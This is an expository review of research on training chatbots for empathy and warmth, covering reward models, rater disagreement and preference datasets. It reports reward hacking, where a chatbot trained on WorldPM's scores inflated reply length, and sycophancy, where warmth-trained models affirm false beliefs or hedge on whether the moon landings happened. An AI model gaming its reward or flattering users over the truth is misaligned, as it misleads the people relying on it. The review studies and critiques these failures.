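WorldPM ranks first on the familiar test set in the table of judges, but it was a poor reward. When Zhang, Sun and colleagues trained a chatbot on its scores, the replies grew to the maximum length within a few training steps. The golden replies were usually longer than the ones they were paired with, and WorldPM had apparently learned that longer is better. That rule was right for nearly all the test pairs, but it failed once a chatbot could control the length of its replies.

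Scoring each reply against a fixed reference, instead of on its own, delayed the runaway growth in reply length from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. Replacing the continuous score with a yes or no also delayed it. Neither change prevented it, but with Echo-N1's reasoning judge, reward rose steadily without the sudden growth in length.

The reward for sounding human had a similar problem. One judge scored the reply alone, and another scored it with the conversation as context. On a set of deliberately tricky examples, the first was right 90.6% of the time and the second 31.3%. But a chatbot trained with the first judge wrote natural-sounding lines that ignored what the user had said, so the researchers had to use the second. Accuracy on held-out pairs is therefore a poor guide to how a reward will work in training, because training pushes a chatbot towards replies that the test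 set doesn't contain.

In PsyCoPref, a third case, the chatbot's win rate rose and then fell as ordinary DPO continued on the fixed pairs. Zhang, Eack and Chen describe this pattern as a sign of reward hacking, though overfitting to those pairs could produce the same curve. Training was steadier on pairs that the chatbot had just generated. In both experiments, a developer could have caught the decline by saving several versions during training and comparing them on an independent measure, but not by watching the training reward alone.

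### Criteria that change during a conversation

The rewards described so far apply the same standard to every turn. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that a user may want reassurance at first, understanding later and practical help at the end. Their method, CARE, generates new scoring criteria for each turn and groups them into cognitive empathy (understanding the user's situation and helping them see it more clearly), affective empathy (recognising and validating feelings) and proactive empathy (helping the user move forward).

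The researchers first trained a program to write criteria on 1,500 examples produced by another language model. At this stage the program gave cognitive empathy the most weight almost regardless of the conversation. The next stage used human preferences. The researchers took real support conversations between people and chatbots, cut them off partway and had GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2 each write the next reply. Three annotators compared each pair of replies without knowing which model had written which, and the majority decided which was better. This produced 2,800 pairs. The preferred replies averaged 76 words and the rejected ones 70, so length predicted preference much less well than in Echo-N1's data.

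The program received a reward when its criteria scored the preferred reply above the rejected one, and a smaller reward when the kind of empathy it weighted most was also the most common kind in the preferred reply. After training, affective empathy had the largest weight early in a conversation, and cognitive empathy overtook it around the eighth turn. Affective empathy also mattered more when the user expressed negative emotions.

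In one example, a user was frustrated by a leaking pipe and a brother who wouldn't respond. Proactive empathy had a weight of 0.45, cognitive empathy 0.30 and affective empathy 0.25. A practical reply averaged 3.5 out of 5 on the proactive and cognitive criteria and 2.5 on the affective ones, for a total of 3.25. In another example, a parent blamed themselves for a son's withdrawal, and affective empathy had the 0.45 weight. With those weights, the reply about the pipe would have scored 3.05, only 0.2 lower. Most of the adaptation to each user therefore has to come from the criteria themselves, such as whether a reply eases self-blame or offers a workable next step.

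An ablation, in which the researchers removed one part of the method at a time, fits this. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on SentientBench, where a simulated user's mood changes over the conversation. The full method scored 91.41, but the score fell to 64.20 with equal weights and to 41.62 with six fixed criteria.

Huang and colleagues also replaced the original rewards in two existing training methods, RLVER and MICA, with CARE's reward. This raised RLVER's SentientBench score from 46.53 to 91.41, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. The size of the improvement depends heavily on which model is the judge. On EMPA, a benchmark of whole conversations, the lead over the best earlier method was 55 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, 44 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 13 with GPT-5.5.

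The criteria were less successful at predicting human choices. On 166 held-out pairs, they scored the preferred reply higher 59.4% of the time and tied 11.5% of the time. With so few pairs, the margin of error on the 59.4% is about 7.5 points. Before training, the program's criteria had scored the preferred reply higher 49.3% of the time. The large benchmark gains are surprising, given that the reward matched human preferences only modestly. Many small nudges in the right direction may add up over training, or the model supplying the scores and the models judging the benchmarks may rate replies similarly.

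In a blind test, fifteen annotators with backgrounds in psychology each read 30 points in conversations, drawn from a pool of 50, and picked the best of three replies at each point. Ignoring ties, CARE's version of RLVER received 51.5% of the choices, MICA 23.9% and the original RLVER 24.6%, when an even split would have given each 33%. The annotators preferred the CARE-trained model's replies, so some of the gain is real. But they saw no difference between MICA and the original RLVER, while the model judges had put MICA far ahead on SentientBench, by 78.98 to 46.53 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Both results may be right, because the annotators read single replies and the model judges followed whole conversations. The blind test still can't confirm that changing the criteria from turn to turn improves a whole conversation.

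Rewarding empathy also didn't make the model warmer on every measure. EQBench3, a test of emotional intelligence, has a separate score for warmth. All three judges gave the CARE-trained models lower warmth scores than MICA, although their overall scores rose. The researchers take this to mean that CARE mainly improves the substance of the support.

### Warmer models that make more mistakes

None of those experiments tested whether a more empathetic chatbot still tells an upset user that they are wrong. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this with five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to be warmer while keeping its meaning and facts. They then used supervised fine-tuning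 to train the five models to imitate the rewritten replies, going through the set twice. An automatic measure and human ratings confirmed that the trained models came across as warmer.

The researchers asked the original and warm models questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, all with known answers. GPT-4o graded the responses, and the researchers checked its grades against human grades. They then repeated the questions with an added remark in which the user said they felt sad, for example, or guessed a wrong answer.

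| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| A statement of emotion | 8.87 |
| A statement of sadness in particular | 11.9 |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.24 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These figures are averages in percentage points, which are easy to confuse with relative increases. If a model got 12 questions in 100 wrong, an increase of 7.43 points would bring that to about 19, a relative increase of roughly 60%. The paper's average relative increase across tasks was 60.3%. By subject, the increases ranged from 4.9 points for general knowledge to 8.6 for medicine. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes particular models and conditions, since the average for a plain question is lower. Oxford Internet Institute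 (2026), in its announcement of the study, gives this range in "per cent", which would be a much smaller effect if read as a relative increase. Warm models were also about 40% more likely to affirm a false belief, and that figure is relative.

The mistakes are often ones that a tone rater might not notice. In one example from the announcement, a user asked whether the Apollo moon landings were real. The original model answered that they were and that the evidence was overwhelming. The warm model answered that it was important to acknowledge the many differing opinions. A rater scoring only respectfulness could easily give the warm model's answer full marks.

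Ibrahim and colleagues also tested other possible causes of the increase in errors. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, which was direct, concise and unemotional. Across the conditions, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so fine-tuning by itself doesn't explain the increase. Warm replies were also shorter, but allowing for length only reduced the average increase from 7.43 to 6.99 points. The warm models hadn't generally become less capable. They did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on one test. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

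The training data is a weak point because the researchers compared only a random 50 of the 3,667 rewritten replies with the originals. Even if all 50 were faithful, up to about 6% of the whole set could have changed in meaning. If GPT-4o softened some corrections while making them kinder, for example, the models would have learned some of their vagueness directly from those replies.

### From warm examples to tone labels

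This study used no tone labels, preference pairs, preference model or reward for training. Its figures therefore can't be used to predict how training on human ratings of compassion would change a chatbot, and the effect could be larger or smaller than the one reported.

The loss of accuracy could be larger with tone ratings because they can directly reward falsehoods. Ibrahim and colleagues told GPT-4o to preserve the facts, but a rater asked only to choose the more compassionate of two replies may pick a comforting error over a plain correction. The loss could be smaller if raters also judge accuracy and reject warm replies that contain mistakes. In RLHF, the penalty for moving away from the original model might also limit the damage, although it limits good changes as much as bad ones.

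Developers still can't assume that tone and accuracy are separate. In this experiment, training on examples meant to differ only in tone changed the answers to factual questions. The researchers suggest that models may have learned a habit from human writing, in which warm people often avoid contradicting each other. If so, any method of making a model's wording warmer could also encourage some of that habit.

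Echo-N1 suggests that training a chatbot on example conversations may harm its other abilities more than training it with an empathy reward. The chatbot's score on the company's own test of memory, consistency and common sense fell from 45.45 to 29.09 after it trained on the examples, then rose to 34.55 after reinforcement learning with the empathy reward. Zhang, Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to the large share of role-play in the examples, so warmth may have contributed little.

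### Who judged the results

In most of these experiments, the main judge was either a model that had also been used in creating the training signal or one from the same model family.

| Experiment | Source of the training signal | Main judge | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsyCoPref | GPT-4o's scores | GPT-4o | Two therapists compared 200 pairs of replies |
| Echo-N1 | Gemini's graded replies, verified by annotators | Gemini 2.5 Pro | A panel of four models, including Gemini, for part of one score |
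| CARE | Criteria trained on people's choices, applied by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.5 | Fifteen annotators in a blind test |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | GPT-4o's warm rewrites | GPT-4o, marking against known answers | People's marking of a sample |

A chatbot trained to score well with GPT-4o should do well when GPT-4o judges it, even if people like it no better. The first two main results therefore can't show whether people would like the trained chatbots better. Huang and colleagues used judges from other companies, which is better, and the much smaller gain on EMPA when GPT-5.5 was the judge suggests why this is necessary. It isn't a full solution, because language models from different companies can make the same mistakes about what a dismissive reply looks like, as Kumar and colleagues found in 2025.

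The two tests with people are more convincing, and the trained model won both. But they were small, and the single replies were judged by experts or annotators rather than by the users they were meant for. A shared taste is least likely to distort the results of the warmth study, because an answer about a drug dose or a historical date is right or wrong whoever marks it. Using GPT-4o for both the rewriting and the marking could still cause errors, but a preference for warm wording would make it too lenient towards the warm models, and they still did worse.

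### Improving warmth and accuracy together

There is some evidence that training for empathy need not damage other abilities. Huang and colleagues tested four CARE-trained models on programming, mathematics and instruction-following. Programming scores rose by 5.83 points on average, mathematics scores hardly changed, and instruction-following scores rose for two models and fell for two. Adding PsyCoPref to a general preference dataset also raised two preference models' scores on a general benchmark, from 83.6% to 86.1% for the smaller model and from 86.6% to 87.2% for the larger.

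However, these tests are poorly suited to detecting a conflict between warmth and accuracy. The warm models in Ibrahim and colleagues' study also did well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, but they made more errors on other questions, even plain ones, and more still when the user expressed sadness or a false belief. CARE-trained models might or might not make similar errors. Testing them would take little work, since the questions already exist.

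Ibrahim and colleagues propose rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists. They leave open whether either would work. Warm wording doesn't prevent a reply from being accurate. For example, a user might write, "My dog died this morning and I feel awful. My other dog has just eaten some onion, but I think onions are fine for dogs." The reply "I'm so sorry about your dog. Onions can poison dogs, though, so please ring a vet now" is both warm and correct.

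It is difficult to reward that reply for the right reason. If the developer pairs it with a cold reply that gives the same advice, training reinforces only the warmth. To reinforce the correction instead, the developer can pair it with an equally sorrowful reply that agrees about the onions. A dataset with many pairs of both kinds would teach the two qualities separately, provided the people rating the second kind knew enough to spot the error.

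## Training experiments on whose ratings count

A chatbot may learn a different tone if different people rate the same replies. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models on ratings from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and White or Black participants. They also varied the rating scale, how they handled disagreement among raters, and the training algorithm.

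### Who rated the replies

The 1,095 participants lived in the US or Germany and joined through Prolific. Each rated five replies from a pool of 1,761, so a typical reply had about three raters. Participants used a five-point scale to say how far they agreed that a reply showed emotional awareness, sensitivity, toxicity, gender stereotyping and helpfulness. Emotional awareness meant correctly identifying and considering the user's emotions, and sensitivity meant giving thoughtful, encouraging and open responses that promote personal growth.

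Every prompt came from a search for gender-related wording, and some were hostile, such as "Why are Australian women so aggressive and stupid?" A model without safety training wrote the replies, sometimes under instructions to answer as an empathetic person or as a believer in patriarchy. When raters marked a reply as emotionally aware, they also marked it as toxic 20.8% of the time. A reply that picks up on a user's anger and joins in could get both labels, so emotional awareness here is not the same as compassion.

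The table lists the statistically significant differences between groups. An odds ratio above 1 means that the first group tended to give higher ratings.

| Groups compared | Quality | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Black and White participants | Emotional awareness | 1.44 |
| Black and White participants | Sensitivity | 1.58 |
| Conservatives and liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 |
| Conservatives and liberals | Sensitivity | 1.28 |
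| Men and women | Toxicity | 0.82 |
| Men and women | Stereotyping | 0.79 |
| Ages 51–60 and 18–30 | Helpfulness | 0.59 |

Ali and colleagues describe the first ratio as a rating "44% higher", but it applies to odds. If 40% of White participants agreed that a reply was emotionally aware, a ratio of 1.44 would mean that about 49% of Black participants agreed. For conservatives and liberals, the same calculation gives 46% and 40%. (The abstract gives 27.9% for conservatives' emotional awareness ratings, which is actually the sensitivity figure.)

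Some of these differences could be due to chance. The researchers tested 14 group differences on each of five qualities. Seven of those 70 tests were significant, when about three or four would look significant by chance alone. The differences between Black and White participants have stronger statistical support than those between conservatives and liberals.

People within each group also disagreed a lot. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 within the six groups, so a rater's group poorly predicts how they will rate a particular reply.

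### Models trained on each group's ratings

Ali and colleagues used DPO to train seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, giving each pair of groups the same number of ratings. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' replies for toxicity, from 0 to 1, and marked each as emotionally aware or not. Two experts checked 50 replies and agreed with GPT-4o-mini's scores 85% of the time on average.

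Models trained on liberals' ratings gave emotionally aware replies 4.9 percentage points more often than models trained on conservatives' ratings. The difference between models trained on White participants' ratings and those trained on Black participants' ratings was 4.6 points. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's.

These results are evidence that the choice of raters affects a model, but they don't show which raters produce a better one. GPT-4o-mini judged every model by a single standard, which may be closer to some groups' views than to others'. A model trained on Black participants' ratings might have scored higher if Black participants had judged it. Having each group rate all the trained models would test this.

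Differences in leniency probably didn't cause the gaps, because DPO uses only which of two replies received the higher rating. The groups must have ranked some replies differently, though a small sample could exaggerate the difference. The 138 Black participants rated five replies each, so the comparison with White participants used at most 690 ratings per group for each quality.

Another result suggests that the emotional awareness score is imprecise. Training on everyone's emotional awareness ratings raised the score by 8.3 points, and training on toxicity ratings alone raised it by 6.8, but the difference was not significant. The models started without safety restraints, so becoming less rude may have been enough to make them seem more aware of feelings.

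### Scale length, voting and algorithm

Ali and colleagues tested rating scales and ways of combining ratings on toxicity only. The table gives the average change from the untrained models.

| Training data | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| Every rating, three-point scale | −0.225 |
| Two-point scale, neutral ratings removed | −0.198 |
| Average rating for each reply | −0.229 |
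| Most common rating for each reply | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating, chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Only replies with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity about 22% more than training on two-point ratings. However, participants used only the five-point scale, and the researchers merged their answers into two points afterwards. People might answer differently if they saw only two options. Removing neutral ratings also left less training data for the two-point version.

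Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information, but averaging the ratings, which removes the disagreement, did nearly as well. The benefit may instead come mostly from using all three ratings of a reply. If the raters give it 1, 2 and 4, no rating has a majority, and the majority-voting procedure picks one at random. This would make majority voting similar to choosing one rater at random, and the two methods did give similar results.

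The unanimous set was also much smaller. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of replies, which leaves about 260 unanimous ones. The paper describes no adjustment for the difference in size.

The researchers combined the toxicity and emotional awareness ratings to compare DPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which a model writes several replies to a prompt and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 8.4 points, while GRPO lowered toxicity by only 0.020 and raised emotional awareness by only 2.9 points. GRPO's effects may have been smaller because it changed the models very little. It moved their scores on a general-knowledge test by at most 0.2 points, whereas DPO on the same ratings moved them by up to 2.2. The result is therefore weak evidence about how GRPO would perform with stronger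 training or a good preference model.

### Predicting how much opinions vary

An ordinary preference model gives each reply one score, so it can represent a split vote only by moving two scores closer together. Fang and colleagues estimate two numbers for each reply: its average appeal, r, and the standard deviation of that appeal, s. For the warm and plain replies to the dog's owner:

P(warm preferred) = Φ[(r for warm − r for plain) / √(s² for warm + s² for plain)]

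Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If both replies had an average appeal of 1, but s were 2 for the warm reply and 1 for the plain one, raters would choose each half the time, even though opinions of the warm reply vary more.

Comparisons alone can't determine r and s, because doubling every r and s leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. Fang and colleagues solve this with extra labels called anchors.

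1. For each pair, the developer records the share of raters who preferred each reply, without reducing it to a majority vote.
2. The developer sets a low and a high quality bar, say at −1 and 1, and labels each reply by which bars it clears.
3. The chances of clearing the two bars determine r and s. If the warm reply has an 84% chance of clearing the low bar and a 50% chance of clearing the high one, those chances correspond to 1 and 0 standard deviations. The bars are 2 apart, so s = 2/(1 − 0) = 2 and r = −1 + 2 × 1 = 1. For the plain reply, chances of 98% and 50% give s = 1 and r = 1.
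4. A network with one output for r and another for the variance, s², learns to fit the preference shares and the anchor labels together.
5. The developer decides how much to penalise variation. Subtracting one s from r gives the warm reply −1 and the plain reply 0, so the plain reply wins.

Fang and colleagues used the scores to pick the best of several replies. When they penalised variation, a separate preference model rated the chosen replies more highly. For tone, the same penalty could favour a bland reply that nobody minds over a condolence that many people value but some find intrusive.

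The experiments tested the method on four general-purpose preference datasets, none specifically about tone. With one dataset and one source of anchors, the method raised accuracy on RewardBench from 71.7% to 80.4%. On a second benchmark, accuracy fell slightly, from 59.3% to 58.2%. The anchor labels came from other models, so although they may help the network judge quality, they aren't direct evidence of how much people disagree about a reply.

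A large s also doesn't show who dislikes the reply or why. The variation could come from differences in taste or from mistakes, as with the pooled 62% preference for the warm reply.

### Modelling groups and choosing a panel

To give different users different replies, a developer needs to know which preferences belong together. Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, group labels in three ways: by similarities in the reasons raters wrote, by an established list of human values, or by raters' backgrounds. Their network learns a set of numbers for each group and adds it to its representation of the text, so the same reply can receive different scores. For preference pairs, it also learns how decisively each group chooses:

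P(first reply preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap/u))

The gap is the difference between the two replies' scores for that group, and u is the group's "temperature". With a gap of 1, the group has an 88% chance of preferring the higher-scoring reply if u is 0.5, and a 62% chance if u is 2.

Grouping raters by their reasons seems more promising for compassion than grouping them by demographics, because people within Ali and colleagues' demographic groups disagreed so much. Some raters might write that a bereaved person needs acknowledgement, and others that a person with a deadline needs the outline. Raters of any age or politics could give either reason. Raters could also be grouped by their own empathy, which Wang and colleagues linked to different rankings.

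Parappan and Henao report better predictions than earlier methods on tasks that include toxicity and preference judgments. But when they group by reasons, the network needs the rater's written reason at test time too. A reason such as "this is cruel" may reveal the label, and a new user hasn't written one, so a chatbot would have to ask what the user wants or guess from the conversation. Similarly, Parappan and Henao note that models of individual raters predict poorly for people who weren't in the training data.

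A developer who needs one reply for everyone can instead choose the panel of raters explicitly. Ali and colleagues cite work on "jury learning", which models individual raters and recovers minority views that majority voting loses. In the earlier example of divided raters, those who like warmth choose the warm reply 90% of the time, and those who find it intrusive choose it 20% of the time. A panel with equal numbers of each would choose it 55% of the time. If 60% of the panel found warmth intrusive, that figure would fall to 48%, and the plain reply would be chosen more often. Stating who is on the panel lets others see and challenge the choice, though it doesn't make the choice neutral.

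### Ratings without a stable preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that labels often don't express a preference, though all these methods assume they do. People may answer a question they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. The researchers list emotional support among the subjects where this could happen, but their main experiments used other kinds of ratings.

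One experiment used PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone rated an identical exchange more than once and gave scores that differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 cases as having no real preference behind them and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. In four others, the rater seemed to have misunderstood or skimmed the task, and one case seemed to reflect a real but unsettled view. Because the cases were chosen for their inconsistency, these proportions don't show how common such ratings are overall. The classification also depended on the researchers' reading of each exchange.

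They then studied PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. For prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the other half. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. This is good evidence that aggregate labels can depend on which raters are included. But the ratings were of harm, and nobody has shown that compassion labels would change as often.

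The link between consistency and high harm scores may also come partly from the scale. Someone who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, while ratings near the middle have more room to vary. A consistency filter could keep people who rate everything at an extreme. In a compassion task, it would keep a rater who gives every reply the top score, although those scores can't help a model choose between replies.

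Ghafouri and colleagues considered whether better statistical models of error could solve the problem. They accept that inconsistency can reflect a weak preference, since someone who picks the warm reply in 75% of contexts probably favours it slightly. But they object that a single error term combines raters who have no opinion with raters who are swayed by irrelevant wording, and the two groups need different treatment. Whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters improves a trained preference model remains an open question.

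This complicates Ali and colleagues' advice to keep every rating. Keeping unstable ratings does little damage if they are random, but the harm ratings leaned in one direction. Ali and colleagues' participants rated each reply only once, so their data can't show whether any unstable ratings were random or leaned in one direction.

### Several acceptable replies, one winner

Raters who must choose between two replies have to reject one, even when they find both acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 participants in Malaysia judged AI answers to questions about topics such as religion, language and work. For each of 107 prompts, three participants marked each of three answers as acceptable or unacceptable and gave a brief reason.

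For 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers had majority support, so picking one winner per prompt would discard other answers that most raters accepted. One set of answers won only 14 prompts but had majority support in 73. In one case, all three raters accepted practical advice about a local proverb, and two also accepted an answer that explained it as a gentle cultural invitation.

Chua and colleagues suggest that such answers are valid from different cultural or practical viewpoints. Some of the written reasons fit this, but the 79% figure doesn't establish it. Raters accepted 65% of all answers. If each acceptance were independent, with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have at least two answers with majority support, so the figure mainly reflects how willing people were to accept answers.

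The researchers didn't train a preference model, but one wouldn't necessarily eliminate the less popular reply. Two replies with similar support would receive similar rewards, though later training could still make the lower-scoring one rare. For tone, the study suggests asking raters which replies are acceptable as well as which they prefer. If 62% of raters prefer the warm reply about the dog but 90% would accept either, a developer has little reason to train the chatbot out of giving the plain reply, and could concentrate on training it to avoid "It was only a dog."

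### Finding the cause of a disagreement

The reason raters disagree determines whether a developer should remove a label, rewrite the guideline or train separate models. The table gives possible ways to investigate a disagreement over the warm and plain replies.

| Possible cause | Example | Useful check | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | A rater clicks the wrong reply | Repeat the same pair later | Fix the rating page or collect more labels |
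| No settled preference | A rater picks whichever reply appears first | Repeat the pair in the opposite order | Offer a "no preference" option |
| Unclear criteria | The guideline doesn't cover silence about the dog | Add a rule and have new raters try it | Keep the rule if agreement improves |
| Different readings of a term | "Compassionate" means sorrow to one rater and practical help to another | Interview raters about the word | Ask about sorrow and help separately |
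| Different values | Raters describe the replies alike but want different ones | Ask which reply they would want, and why | Model the groups or choose a panel openly |

Having raters judge the same pairs twice is a sensible first check, and a small sample of pairs may be enough. If raters match their own earlier choices 90% of the time but match each other only 60% of the time, their differences are mostly stable. If they match themselves only 60% of the time, many of the labels are unstable, and it is too early to model individual tastes.

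Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistent ratings don't show whether raters disagree because they have different values or because they read a term differently. Two raters can each be consistent while one always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and the other always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". Interviews can reveal these different readings, but they work best alongside repeat ratings, which Jafari and colleagues' study of psychiatrists didn't include.

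A developer can ask raters separate questions to find out whether they interpret the replies differently or want different things from them. Raters first say whether each reply acknowledges the dog's death and whether it gives a usable outline, then choose the reply they would want to receive. If they agree on the first two questions but repeatedly disagree on the third, they probably understand the replies the same way and want different things.

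## Evidence from preference datasets and deployed chatbots

Most preference datasets record only which reply people chose, not how warm they found it. Researchers can still measure the replies' tone afterwards and check whether people tended to choose the warmer one. Records from deployed chatbots can show what happened when a company trained on its users' reactions.

### Compassion scores in PRISM

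*Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 7,960 English conversations from PRISM, in which people from 74 countries talked to 21 language models. Each participant wrote an opening message, saw two to four replies, and rated each one from "Terrible" to "Perfect" on a 100-point slider. The conversation continued with the model whose reply scored highest.

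The compassion scores came from Google Jigsaw's Perspective API, a program that estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that a text identifies with other people's feelings or shows concern, empathy or support for them. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues gave nearly the same definition to their raters of news comments. A score of 0.9 means an estimated 90% chance that the text shows some compassion, and doesn't measure how much. The paper doesn't compare the scores with people's judgments of how compassionate the replies were.

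The table shows how a reply's rating and its odds of being the top-rated reply changed when the program's probability for an attribute rose by 0.1 and the other attributes stayed the same.

| Attribute | Change in rating | Change in odds of ranking first |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and nuance | +12.9% | +10.9% |
| Compassion | +1.8% | No clear change |
| Respect | No clear change | No clear change |
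| Curiosity | −1.6% | +3.3% |
| Personal story | −6.3% | −4.3% |
| Toxicity | −6.4% | +7.6% |

These percentages are calculated from the paper's coefficients. The paper itself gives 23.8% for reasoning and 18.2% for nuance, because Kyrychenko and colleagues divided the effect of moving from 0 to 1 by ten, although effects on a logarithmic scale compound. The correction hardly changes the figure for compassion.

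A reply with a rating of 60 would therefore gain about one point if its compassion probability rose by 0.1, and about 11 points if it rose from 0 to 1. But compassion didn't help a reply beat the others in the same conversation. This may be because the user's message influences both the replies and the ratings. Compassionate messages strongly predicted compassionate replies, and people who write such messages may also rate generously. The researchers' statistical model allows for differences between users and conversations, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. Comparing replies to the same message mostly avoids it.

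Pairwise training uses only comparisons of that kind, so PRISM gives little reason to expect that a preference model trained on all of it would learn to reward compassion. The conversations also weren't mainly about distress. Participants could talk about anything they liked, discuss their values, or discuss something controversial, and many of these conversations probably didn't involve anyone who needed comfort.

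The link between compassion and ratings didn't clearly differ by age, gender or ethnicity. The estimate was slightly higher for participants under 45 than for older ones, but the evidence for a difference fell well short of the researchers' threshold. However, reasoning and nuance raised White participants' ratings more than other participants', and people under 45 marked down personal stories and toxic replies more than older participants did.

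This result is compatible with Ali and colleagues' finding that Black participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness than White participants. Ali and colleagues compared how high each group's ratings were, whereas Kyrychenko and colleagues tested how much a group's overall ratings depended on compassion. The PRISM analysis also put all non-White participants into one group, which could hide opposite preferences within it.

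### Which traits win votes

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, had a language model compare the two replies in each preference pair. For every trait on a long list, such as politeness or verbosity, the model picked the reply that showed more of it, or answered "both" or "neither". The researchers then calculated how closely these picks matched people's choices:

strength = κ × relevance

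Relevance is the share of pairs in which the model picked a single reply, and κ is Cohen's kappa for those pairs. Suppose the model picks one reply as more polite in 60% of pairs, and people choose that reply in 60% of those. Kappa is (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.2, and strength is 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.12.

Much of the data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Findeis (2026), in *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, compares it to a blind taste test, in which nobody has to define what makes an answer good. In 10,000 conversations from mid-2024, the traits most associated with winning were structured formatting (strength 0.17), verbosity (0.16), factual correctness (0.11), more examples (0.10) and confidence (0.10). None of these traits involves warmth. Even the strongest preference is mild.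 If every pair differed in structure, a strength of 0.17 would mean that people chose the better-structured reply 58.5% of the time.

Replies that were concise (−0.09) or avoidant in tone (−0.07) were more likely to lose, and replies that ended with a follow-up question were very slightly more likely to lose (−0.03). The result for questions fits the one from TalkLife, where replies that asked about someone's feelings got fewer likes. In PRISM, however, curiosity slightly raised a reply's chance of ranking first, so the evidence on questions is mixed.

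For PRISM, Findeis and colleagues report that people favoured more polite and less casual language, whereas Kyrychenko and colleagues found no clear link between people's choices and how respectful a reply was. The two methods could easily give different results. The first looks at each trait separately, so if a polite reply wins because it is also well reasoned, the win still counts in favour of politeness. The second adjusts for reasoning, so it would attribute most of that win to reasoning.

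The preference for long replies was stronger in another dataset, MultiPref. Its strength was 0.30 to 0.32 among expert raters, 0.37 among non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo as a rater. A developer who replaces experts with a model judge may therefore get a somewhat stronger preference for length.

### Validation in preference data

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that five AI assistants often gave way to users' mistaken views. In the human preference data they examined, agreeing with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which reply people chose. People and preference models also sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. These results concern agreement, which does not determine whether a reply is warm or cold.

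*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies social sycophancy, which is closer to warmth. The paper defines it as excessive protection of a user's "face", the self-image the user wants to keep up. GPT-4o marked whether each reply validated the user's emotions or perspective, whether it was indirect (hedging instead of giving clear guidance), and whether it accepted the user's framing of the situation. It labeled pairs of replies to 1,445 requests for personal advice, and 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset for training helpful and harmless chatbots.

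| Pairs | Feature | Preferred replies | Rejected replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | Validation | 38% | 33% |
| Personal advice | Indirectness | 58% | 54% |
| Personal advice | Accepting the framing | 18% | 19% |
| HH-RLHF | Validation | 5% | 4% |
| HH-RLHF | Indirectness | 47% | 41% |
| HH-RLHF | Accepting the framing | 55% | 55% |

The differences in validation and indirectness are statistically significant but small. In advice pairs where only one reply validated the user, that reply would have won about 55% of the time if validation in one reply were independent of validation in the other. The share would be higher if replies to the same message tend to be alike.

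This study and the PRISM analysis aren't fully independent. In an earlier version, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), 946 of the 1,404 requests for advice came from PRISM. Another 99 came from UltraFeedback, where an AI supplied the labels, so the result doesn't reflect only human preferences. The two studies are consistent with a modest preference for warmth when someone asks for personal advice and little or none across conversations in general.

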